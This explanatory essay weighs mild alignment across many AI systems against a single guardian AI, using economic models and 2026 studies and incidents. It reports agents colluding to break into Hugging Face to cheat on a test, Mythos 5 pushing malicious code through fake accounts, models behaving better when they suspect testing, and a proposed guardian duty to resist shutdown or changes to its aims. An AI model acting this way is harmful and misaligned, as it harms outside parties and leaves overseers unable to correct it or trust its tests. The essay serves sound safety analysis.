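Forethought's work on moral public goods includes a model of what happens when many parties each care a little about the same thing. Its parties are people dividing up resources in a distant future, but AI systems could take their place. Each person *i* can spend money on three goods:

*u*ᵢ = √*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x*ᵢ is what the person spends on basic needs such as food and shelter, where each extra unit of spending matters less than the last. They spend *y*ᵢ on private projects that nobody else values, such as simulations of themselves. The variable *g* is everyone's total spending on a shared good that all of them value slightly, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. For AI systems, *x* would be spending on what a system needs to keep running, *y* on its own goals, and *g* on human welfare.

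A dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 to a person's utility, five billion times the 5 × 10⁻¹² added by a dollar spent on the shared good. Once a person has spent *x* dollars on basic needs, the next dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√*x*), which is more than 0.025 until *x* reaches 400.

Forethought assumes that there is $100 trillion to spend and that ten billion people exist:

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private projects | Shared good |
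|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | the rest | $0 |
| Ten billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| The same people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone who controls all $100 trillion spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on private projects, because even with that much money they gain more from one more dollar of private projects than from one more dollar of the shared good. If ten billion people have $10,000 each and decide separately, each reasons the same way and spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on private projects.

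If people coordinate by agreeing to match each other's spending, each dollar a person spends on the shared good raises the total by ten billion dollars, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's utility. A dollar spent on private projects adds half as much, so nobody spends anything on them. After the first $100, a dollar spent on basic needs also adds less than 0.05, so each person spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good.

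Everyone gains from the agreement, but each person also has a strong reason to break it. Without the agreement, each person's utility is √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260. With it, each gets √100 = 10 from basic needs and 495 from the shared good, or 505 in total. Someone who breaks the agreement while everyone else keeps it gets 260 from their own money and still gets the 495, for a total of 755.

### How many systems it takes

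In the model, coordination only works if there are enough people to make up for how little each of them cares. Each values private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, so at least five billion people have to take part before the shared good gets any money. More generally, if a system values a unit of resources spent on human welfare at a fraction *m* of what it values the same unit spent on its own goals, and *N* systems take part, the agreement benefits them when

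*N* × *m* > 1

A hundred AI systems would each have to value human welfare more than a hundredth as much as their own goals, while a million systems would each need to value it just over a millionth as much. Forethought thinks people might value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and possibly even a few billion times. It concludes that spreading power among thousands, millions or even billions of people could be valuable.

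Copies of one model may not count as separate systems in the formula. An agreement helps because each party values the shared good no matter who provides it, but places no value on the others' private projects. If a thousand copies all pursue the same further goal, each values the others' contributions to that goal as much as its own. They then gain nothing by switching to human welfare together, so the formula treats them as a single system. Copies whose goals concern only their own tasks would count separately.

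Forethought makes a related point about agents that reason alike. If such an agent treats its own decision as evidence of what the others will decide, it can't expect to free-ride, because keeping its own money would mean the others keep theirs. Copies of one model may be more likely than strangers to reason this way. But the benefit depends on how many of the agents share the common goal compared with how many share the same private goal, so copies that share both goals gain little.

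Soares's objection also affects how many systems share the job. If a hundred systems are split evenly among four ideas of human welfare, only 25 contribute to each. Each system would then need to value its own version at more than a twenty-fifth of its other goals, and some of those versions might be terrible for people.

### Preferences that change the result

The model assumes linear preferences for private projects and for the shared good, so the millionth unit of either is worth as much as the first. A weaker preference can then receive nothing. Someone who likes coffee a hundred times as much as tea, and never tires of either, buys only coffee, rather than one cup of tea for every hundred cups of coffee.

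Forethought considers linear preferences plausible for a very rich future, in which people would quickly satisfy the wants that have limits and spend the rest of their wealth on those that don't. It also expects people with limited wants to trade away distant resources to people without such limits. But it is very unsure what preferences people will have, and it tested other kinds.

The next table uses Forethought's formulas to calculate the share of resources that goes to human welfare. For illustration, it assumes 1,000 units of resources, which belong either to one system or to a hundred equal systems.

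| Preferences | One system | A hundred, without coordination | A hundred, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: welfare counts 0.02 as much as a system's own goals | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diminishing returns: √*x* + 0.1√*g* | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Limited own goals: complete after 1 unit, then welfare counts 0.005 per unit | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed share: 1% to welfare, whatever it costs | 1% | 1% | 1% |

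With diminishing returns, a hundred uncoordinated systems spend less on the shared good than one system does. A single rich system satisfies most of its own wants and has resources left over, while each of the hundred has less to spend and still wants more for itself. Coordination more than makes up for this in that case, but not in the row with limited goals, where the hundred systems have a hundred sets of wants to satisfy first. In every case Forethought checked, coordination increased spending on the shared good or left it the same, while spreading resources more widely sometimes reduced it.

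The last row resembles how people give to charity today. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought, they rarely give a larger share of their income. Christiano's measure of kindness also fits this row best, because a system that always devotes a billionth of its resources to people would do so whether it was alone or one of many.

Preferences of this kind explain part of the disagreement about whether a lone AI would spare people. A billionth of everything an AI could ever reach may still be enormous, so an AI that valued people at a fixed amount of resources, and always wanted more, might decide that sparing them wasn't worth it. Keeping existing people alive also takes a limited amount of resources, while the shared good in Forethought's model can absorb any amount of money. A lone, mildly aligned AI might therefore keep existing people alive but spend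 nothing on a better future for people.

### Making every system pay

Voluntary agreements are a weak way to get the contributions. Forethought examines assurance contracts, in which people agree to contribute only if enough others sign. If everybody has to sign, one refusal ends the deal. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope to be among the 10 per cent who don't contribute, and signs only if their signature is likely to decide the outcome.

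Suppose 1,000 people each value the shared good at 1 per cent of their private goods, and the contract takes effect if 900 sign. In the case Forethought solves, each person signs with about 89.5 per cent probability, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 per cent, the contract succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If they value the good at 0.001 per cent, the contract succeeds only 0.001 per cent of the time, although each signer would pay $1 for a $900 benefit.

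AI systems might be better than people at agreeing to fund a shared good. Forethought thinks a contract that everyone has to sign might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others can read. However, an agent that expects such a contract has a reason to change itself so that it no longer cares about the shared good, because the others would then fund what it originally wanted without asking it to contribute. If every system did this, none would care about the good and nobody would fund it. An AI system that can modify itself, or build successors with different goals, could do this far more easily than a person.

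Forethought therefore prefers taxation by a government, combined with widely distributed power. Taxes also make people who don't care about the shared good contribute. Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in *Moral public goods*, which imagines a kingdom of a thousand rich nobles and a million peasants. Every noble would like all the nobles to help the peasants, but none thinks it worthwhile to help alone, so a tax can leave both rich and poor better off. One reader objected that the example depends on every noble being charitable enough to support the tax but not enough to give alone. If care varies more, someone may care enough to act alone, as the first system did in the example with 5, 3 and 1.

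Enforcing a tax on AI systems would take an authority that can compel even the strongest of them to contribute. That authority would be nearly as strong as a guardian, so it would bring back some of the concentrated power that mild alignment in every system might otherwise avoid. Taxes also work best for goods that add up, such as food and energy. They work less well for security, because one hostile system outside the agreement could still attack. Mild care can therefore be enough for much of human welfare if many systems with different goals share it, understand it in roughly the same way, and can't avoid contributing.

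### Why a guardian needs strong care

Under linear preferences, one powerful system with mild care for people is the worst case. It spends nothing on them, and it has nobody to share the burden with or to make it contribute. A hundred mildly aligned systems that don't coordinate also spend nothing on people, but they could still reach an agreement or accept a tax. With diminishing returns, the single system spends more on people than the hundred do without coordination, but far less than they would with enforcement.

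In Forethought's example, a lone decision-maker would have to care five billion times as much about the shared good before spending anything on it. Beyond that point it would spend almost everything on it, so if a guardian's alignment fell slightly short, people could lose nearly all of what they hoped to get from it. However, only the strength of its care relative to its other goals matters, so a guardian with few goals of its own would need to care much less than one with large ambitions. Developers could therefore also make a guardian safer by limiting its other goals.

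## Does mild alignment hold when AI systems act in groups?

The models of shared care assumed that every system has a fixed amount of care for people and tested whether that amount is enough. In practice, how a system treats people may change with its task and with what the systems around it are doing, so systems that spare people when tested alone may not do so when they work together.

Mild alignment in every system would protect people only if each system held back from harming them even when harm would help it finish a difficult task, when other systems were already doing the harm, and when it could see no harmless way to succeed. Since one willing system can be enough to do the damage, it would also help if one system's objection stopped the others.

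A failure counts against mild alignment only if the system had little to lose by holding back. In the experiments and incidents studied so far, holding back would have meant at most a failed test or less profitable work. A system that harms people to avoid such small losses cares more about finishing its task than about those people, so it is not even mildly aligned.

### Agents that see a majority against them

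In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how readily a language model abandons its own leaning when others disagree. They formed groups of 50 agents running on the same model and gave each agent one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it what the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The researchers did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

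They describe the state of a group by a number *m*, the supporters of the first opinion minus the supporters of the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost all models and opinions, one formula fits the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion:

*P*(*m*) = ½ (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)])

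The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so *P* rises from 0 to 1 as support for the first opinion grows. The number *β* measures how strongly the majority influences the agent, and at *β* = 0 the agent chooses at random. The number *h* is the model's own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. The formula adds *m* and *h*, so a leaning of 0.1 cancels an opposing majority of 55 per cent to 45. Against a larger majority, the agent will probably go along with the others.

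The same formula describes how the atoms in a magnet line up with one another, and physicists know when such a system can get stuck. If *β* is greater than 1, a group can remain on the side its members lean against as long as their leaning is smaller than

*h*c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a pull of 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881. Half of 0.881 is 0.441, so the threshold is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

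If we call a leaning "mild" when it is below the threshold, we can compare a mild leaning of 0.1 with a stronger one of 0.4, both with a pull of 2. The table gives the chance that the next agent chooses the side the model favours:

| Agents already on the favoured side | Leaning of 0.1 | Leaning of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 (10%) | 6% | 17% |
| 15 of 50 (30%) | 23% | 50% |
| 25 of 50 (50%) | 60% | 83% |
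| 35 of 50 (70%) | 88% | 96% |

The favoured side gains supporters whenever the chance of choosing it is higher than its present share. With a leaning of 0.4, this is true in every row, and the group recovers even if all 50 agents start on the other side. With a leaning of 0.1, the group recovers from an even split, but if only 15 agents start on the favoured side, that number falls to one or two. The tipping point is about 20 agents. A leaning that counts as mild here can still look strong in a test. At the threshold of 0.27, an agent in an evenly split group would choose the favoured side about 74 per cent of the time.

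Many real leanings were mild in this sense. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell below the threshold for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for the Gemini model in the study, and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. To check the threshold, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with about 95 per cent of the agents on the wrong side. The threshold correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. Majority influence also tended to be stronger in larger models within the same family, and in groups of up to 500 agents, the leaning tended to weaken as the group grew.

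The researchers also added "fixed" agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removed them. Gemma normally leans towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 35 fixed agents supporting "biological sex classification" joined a group of 50, the group switched to that opinion and did not switch back after the fixed agents left. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after 225 fixed agents had joined and left.

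Thirty-five agents are a lot to add to a group of 50, so this example does not show that a few bad systems can corrupt a large population. But the threshold varies. With a pull of 2 and a leaning of 0.1, De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives about 15 fixed agents for every 50 ordinary ones, and they report that fewer than 10 per cent can be enough for some pairs.

Conformity can also protect people. In the last row of the table, where 35 of 50 agents are already on the favoured side, even a mild leaning gives an 88 per cent chance that the next agent joins them. If most systems start out refraining from harm, the others may conform. The main dangers would be too few systems refraining at the start or a large influx of hostile ones.

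The experiment tested opinions, however, and neither choice harmed anyone. The agents had no task and no memory, even of their own last answer, so they had little to go on except the majority in a list of votes. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite opinion from the one it would reach from an even split, regardless of whether either opinion is good for people. One of their opinion pairs is pizza and pasta. Rewording the question did not change the curve's shape but sometimes moved a pair across the threshold. A model's leaning against poisoning a river may be much stronger than its leaning on tax policy, but nobody has measured it this way.

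### Teams with a job to finish

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared single agents with teams in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They gave both the same 12 tasks and ran both on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants writing a proposal for a client. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the most profitable answer was often harmful. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns worked on the proposal by email. To make the comparison fair, the researchers told the single agent to imagine a discussion among members of a consultancy before writing.

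In the other two tasks, agents acting as a project manager and several programmers built software. One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In both tasks, the agents could not fully satisfy both the business goal and the ethical goal.

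When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics across the 12 tasks. Another AI model scored the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from the document Anthropic uses to train Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found a similar difference, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

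One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues describe a single agent that recognised that the most profitable strategy was predatory lending and proposed a financial health programme instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically, along with a plan to attract less attention from regulators. On this task, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

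Shen and colleagues traced the difference to how the teams divided the work. An agent responsible for the whole proposal usually considered whom it might hurt, but an agent that only searched the web or projected revenue did not. Some agents objected, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software team, an agent that had built a balanced way of ranking news approved another agent's plan to favour false stories without pointing out the conflict.

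A few willing agents can carry out a harmful proposal without the rest, which makes it like a best-shot good for those who want it. An agent that quietly refuses to take part avoids doing harm itself but may not protect anyone. This is a serious problem for giving every system mild alignment, because a system that cares only a little is more likely to withdraw than to try to stop the others.

However, adding well-behaved agents helped. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams and varied how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics. Proposals became more ethical as the share of agents without such instructions grew, while how the team was organised made little difference.

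The results also depended on the model. The next table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two rows, the newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams. In the last row, single agents and teams became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. The OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap, but this is not reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

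The study measured written proposals and small programs and did not affect any real borrowers or patients. Aligning each agent better sometimes makes the team better aligned, but developers cannot count on it. Simple review steps did not close the gap, and Shen and colleagues leave other remedies, such as agents that monitor the team, to future research.

### Hundreds of agents in a real attack

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way. Some agents found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

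Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. At the attack's height, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

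The agents mostly hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. In a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that it was going beyond what the test allowed, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

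Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another continued with the attack but decided, because of the ethical risk, not to restart or delete the company's machines. Both agents limited their own behaviour, but the attack continued.

One objection did change what another agent did. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and first asked for consent on the message board. A second agent vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. The objection worked because the first agent had asked and was prepared to accept the answer. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

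None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where most of the readers were taking part.

The agents also cooperated unusually well. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding on the message board. Agents shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some gave up their remaining chance of passing the test to run experiments for the others. Systems that cooperate this well could work together to protect people, but these agents used that ability to do harm.

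The incident is strong evidence about a few models but much weaker evidence about AI systems in general. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The incident was therefore closer to one or two systems making the same choice hundreds of times than to 700 independent failures. OpenAI had also trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, which may have led them to treat messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. They warn that these copies made mistakes and often sided with the agents, so the small numbers of refusals and objections are approximate.

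### Whether each agent was aligned to begin with

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the results of De Marzo and Shen to argue that aligning individual systems is not enough to make society safe. Großmann reasons that if a system's alignment is supposed to justify using it, that alignment has to hold when the system interacts with other aligned systems. If people need a separate guarantee for the group, the guarantee for each member does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people, institutions and changing incentives, so people would have to establish alignment again at each level.

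Großmann also describes how acceptable acts can combine to cause harm. A small group of hackers may be about to give up on a target because they do not know its software. An AI system could make the attack possible by explaining how the software is built, helping them read its records and adapting some existing code, even though each answer might be acceptable on its own. Mild alignment is poorly suited to preventing this kind of harm because no single answer gives a system an obvious reason to stop.

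This argument shows that tests of a group's members alone cannot establish whether the group is safe. Aligning the members may still be useful, and Großmann accepts that many applications do not need perfect alignment. Großmann also notes that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

That leaves two explanations for the failures. The agents may never have been reliably aligned, in which case developers should put more effort into aligning each system. Or groups may be able to undo sound alignment, in which case developers also need to change how systems work together. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that both explanations are partly right, since better training nearly closed the gap on the proposals and the sepsis task but not on news recommendations.

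### What a model says and what it does

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, is relevant to the first explanation because it tested models one at a time. In July 2026, during the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project, then set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

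In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation without internet access. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the test allowed it.

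After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was not allowed. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then used a new section of the summary to tell the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found led to the conclusion that nobody real would be hurt.

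Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models. Six of them (Mythos 5, three other Claude models and two from OpenAI) often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real. Among the models that attacked, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about real harm.

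Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work better when a model answers a direct question than when it works through a long, difficult task. If so, developers who test models by asking about their values would greatly overestimate how many are mildly aligned. They might conclude that every system cares about people when the systems only answer questions about people correctly.

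The replay did not involve a group, so conformity cannot explain the attacks. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which an agent using the same model, Mythos 5, left written instructions so that other agents taking the same test could coordinate with it.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Someone who favours mild alignment everywhere could reply that these failures are limited to models that are being replaced. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents on most of Anthropic's tasks. In the UK replay, Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. Harm on this scale also appears to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as serious.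 The search did not cover the UK incident.

The low number of incidents is reassuring about everyday work, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. In the UK test, where it had both, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in about a fifth of its runs. Mild alignment has to hold in situations like this too, because copies of one model with the same opportunity and reason to misbehave are likely to do so together.

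The improvement in the newest models is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, and that models that suspected this generally did not attack. They think this may explain part of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently when it is sure nobody is checking.

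A better experiment would test newer models in situations they could not distinguish from real work, both alone and among copies already doing harm. Such situations are becoming difficult to create. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Until researchers can run these tests, they cannot tell whether a model that refrains from harm in the laboratory would also refrain elsewhere. Relying on mild alignment in every AI system requires knowing this for every powerful one.

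## Specifying a guardian: its mandate, its strength and who controls it

With a guardian, people have to ensure good behavior in one AI system instead of in every powerful one. But they would have to trust that system much more, because it would be able to overrule all the others. Its designers have to decide what its job is, how strong it must be, who can give it orders, and whether to build one system or several.

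The idea is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word *singleton* for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes one way to get there, in which an AI improves itself until it has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. The paper itself defines the term more narrowly, as having an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. This definition suits a guardian better, since a guardian must stop attacks but doesn't need to rule. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch over the world and hold back more advanced AI until people understood it better.

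### A broad mandate: care for people

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has made the best-known case for AI that cares about people in general. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in August 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, because both help with almost any other goal. Hinton therefore thinks people will not stay in charge by being stronger. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because the mother cares about the baby. He also thinks most AIs with a maternal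 instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die.

Hinton talks about AI mothers in the plural, so his proposal isn't strictly a plan for one guardian. It asks for strong care in every system, which is harder to achieve than either route compared here. But it is the clearest argument for giving a guardian a broad mandate, because a system that cares about people will respond to dangers that nobody thought to list, such as a slow loss of fresh water or a new kind of addiction.

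*2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Hinton, at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, questioned whether a protective drive could survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. The earlier argument partly answers this doubt. A mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child, and an AI that cared about people would have the same reason to leave its care alone. But an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care would protect that idea just as firmly, so developers would have to get the care right before the system could resist correction. They are still far from doing so. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them.

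The comparison with a mother is also awkward because mothers make decisions for their babies, and adults do not want a guardian to do that for them. A guardian with a broad mandate might forbid a dangerous sport, then an experimental medical treatment, then a vote it thought unwise. It could give a good reason each time, so the failure would show up over time, as the guardian made more of the decisions people used to make and they had fewer chances to refuse its help.

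### A narrow mandate: keeping the peace

Eric Neyman, who works on aligning AI, proposes a much smaller job for the guardian in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025). Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing to build a superintelligence, that AI will go from assisting people to far surpassing them within a year or two, and that developers have basically learned how to build an AI they can trust. Neyman thinks the world would still be dangerous, because a small group could use AI to release a plague, or a country falling behind could start a nuclear war to keep its rival from winning.

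The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, prevents anyone else from becoming strong enough to challenge it, and does little more. Neyman's guardian would do the same among countries. The table lists its duties, with hard cases that come mostly from readers' comments on the essay:

| Duty | What the guardian would do | A hard case |
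|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism | China sends police instead of soldiers to arrest people in Taiwan |
| Watch for threats | Observe the world just closely enough to keep the peace | A hidden laboratory is much harder to see than an army |
| Prevent competing superintelligences | Block training runs that might create one, or audit the result | A country wants a powerful AI of its own |
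| Protect itself | Resist shutdown and changes to its aims, except through an agreed procedure | The guardian is faulty and the procedure is deadlocked |
| Stop early claims to space | Turn back probes sent to occupy a claimed region | Any rule for opening up space later will favour someone |
| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | Stop a dictatorship from using AI to make itself permanent | The dictatorship threatens no other country |
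| Stop underhanded bargaining | Forbid extortion between countries | Most bargaining uses leverage of some kind |

Neyman expects the guardian to do most of this without fighting. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would tell Russia the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the guardian would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

The guardian would leave ordinary murders and small disputes to national governments. It would not decide how people divide up the universe or stop countries from voluntarily forming a world government. Neyman also accepts that the powers might have to write in exceptions. For example, China might join only if the guardian ignored an invasion of Taiwan, an exception Neyman would regret.

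Rival AI systems get the most attention because they are the biggest threat to the guardian's ability to do anything else. Preventing dangerous training runs is the simpler method, but countries will want strong AI for medicine, industry and prestige. The guardian could instead let them build it and audit the result, which could mean supervising the whole training process. Neyman does not want the limit on other systems to be permanent, so the guardian would keep improving itself, and any system it could safely oversee would become legal. It might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. The mandate is therefore broader than it looks, since the guardian would also be an investor, a researcher and a regulator of everyone else's AI.

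Several readers thought the list was already too long. Surveillance, control of rival systems and self-protection help the guardian keep the peace, but the rules on space, dictatorship and bargaining do not. One reader said no major country would accept such additions, and doubted that any would even give up the option of invading as a last resort. On this view, if people face extinction, the guardian should only prevent it, and if they don't, they should aim for something better than a guardian.

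Another reader had independently arrived at a smaller version of the guardian, which only stops anyone from creating another powerful, self-improving AI. This reader would also have it stop engineered plagues and other self-replicating weapons, and thought the difficulties began with general peacekeeping. A designer could therefore limit the guardian to rival AI, or to rival AI and self-replicating weapons, and leave wars to diplomats. Each further duty protects people from more dangers but requires another judgement about who is in the right.

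Readers also disagreed about surveillance. One pointed out that a human inspector who searches a house for a bioweapon can't forget what else was there, whereas people could erase everything from an AI inspector's memory except its report. Another replied that the public would have no reason by default to believe the memory had been erased, and that once such searches became normal, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

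Somebody also has to interpret the mandate. Neyman suggests a court-like panel, or instructing the guardian to do whatever a certain group of people would agree on, or whatever would be a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. But a reader mentioned evidence that training a model in one narrow behaviour can change its behaviour in many other areas. If so, a guardian trained to keep the peace would probably pick up other values too, and countries could not count on it to be neutral.

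A narrow mandate can fail even if the guardian carries it out perfectly. In a story by Conitzer, humans who work for ants spear an anteater and feel deeply satisfied. Later the ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans don't know what to do or whether it is any of their business, so they carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse. A similar decline might happen under a peacekeeping guardian. One of Neyman's readers worried that people could gradually lose power to AI systems without any war, though enforced peace might also reduce the economic pressure on countries to hand over that power. People would have to look for signs of failure in their health, their incomes and how much say they still had, because the guardian's own record would show no wars and no plagues.

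### Changing it or retiring it

Neyman wants the guardian to be temporary. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it, but only by consensus. The rules would not name any countries, because a rule that named the United States and China might still give them special rights after they were no longer major powers, as if an old treaty still gave great power to the Vatican.

The guardian also has a duty to resist every change that does not follow the agreed procedure, so if the designers get the procedure wrong, the guardian will defend the mistake. A reader raised a further problem about bargaining. Countries negotiate today knowing that war is possible if talks fail. If the guardian forbids war, the outcome of any negotiation about retiring it will depend on what happens when nobody agrees. On Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they already own, but space has no such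 starting point.

A different rule would make the guardian's authority expire. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent authority with a limited task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and requires that people renew it at regular intervals. Under Neyman's rule, one major power that benefits from the guardian can keep it in place by voting against its retirement. If renewal also required consensus, one major power could end the guardian by refusing to renew it. Neyman's rule is safer if hostile systems are waiting for the guardian to leave, and expiry is safer if the guardian itself is the main danger.

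Either rule depends on the guardian's obedience. Rost recalls the Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for no more than six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. But Romans expected a dictator to step down and could punish him if he didn't, whereas nobody could enforce the term of a guardian stronger than every army. The first sign of trouble might be a legal argument from the guardian that the vote was irregular or that an emergency had suspended the procedure. People could rehearse by ordering it to give up a minor duty for a week, although it might obey in rehearsals and refuse a real order.

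### How strong it has to be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model describes a race between two AI systems, and a designer can also use it to work out how large a lead a guardian needs. Each system first goes through a *takeoff*, which ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The second system starts its takeoff later, and this delay is the lag. The model assumes both takeoffs take the same time, so the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the lag plus the rival's defence.

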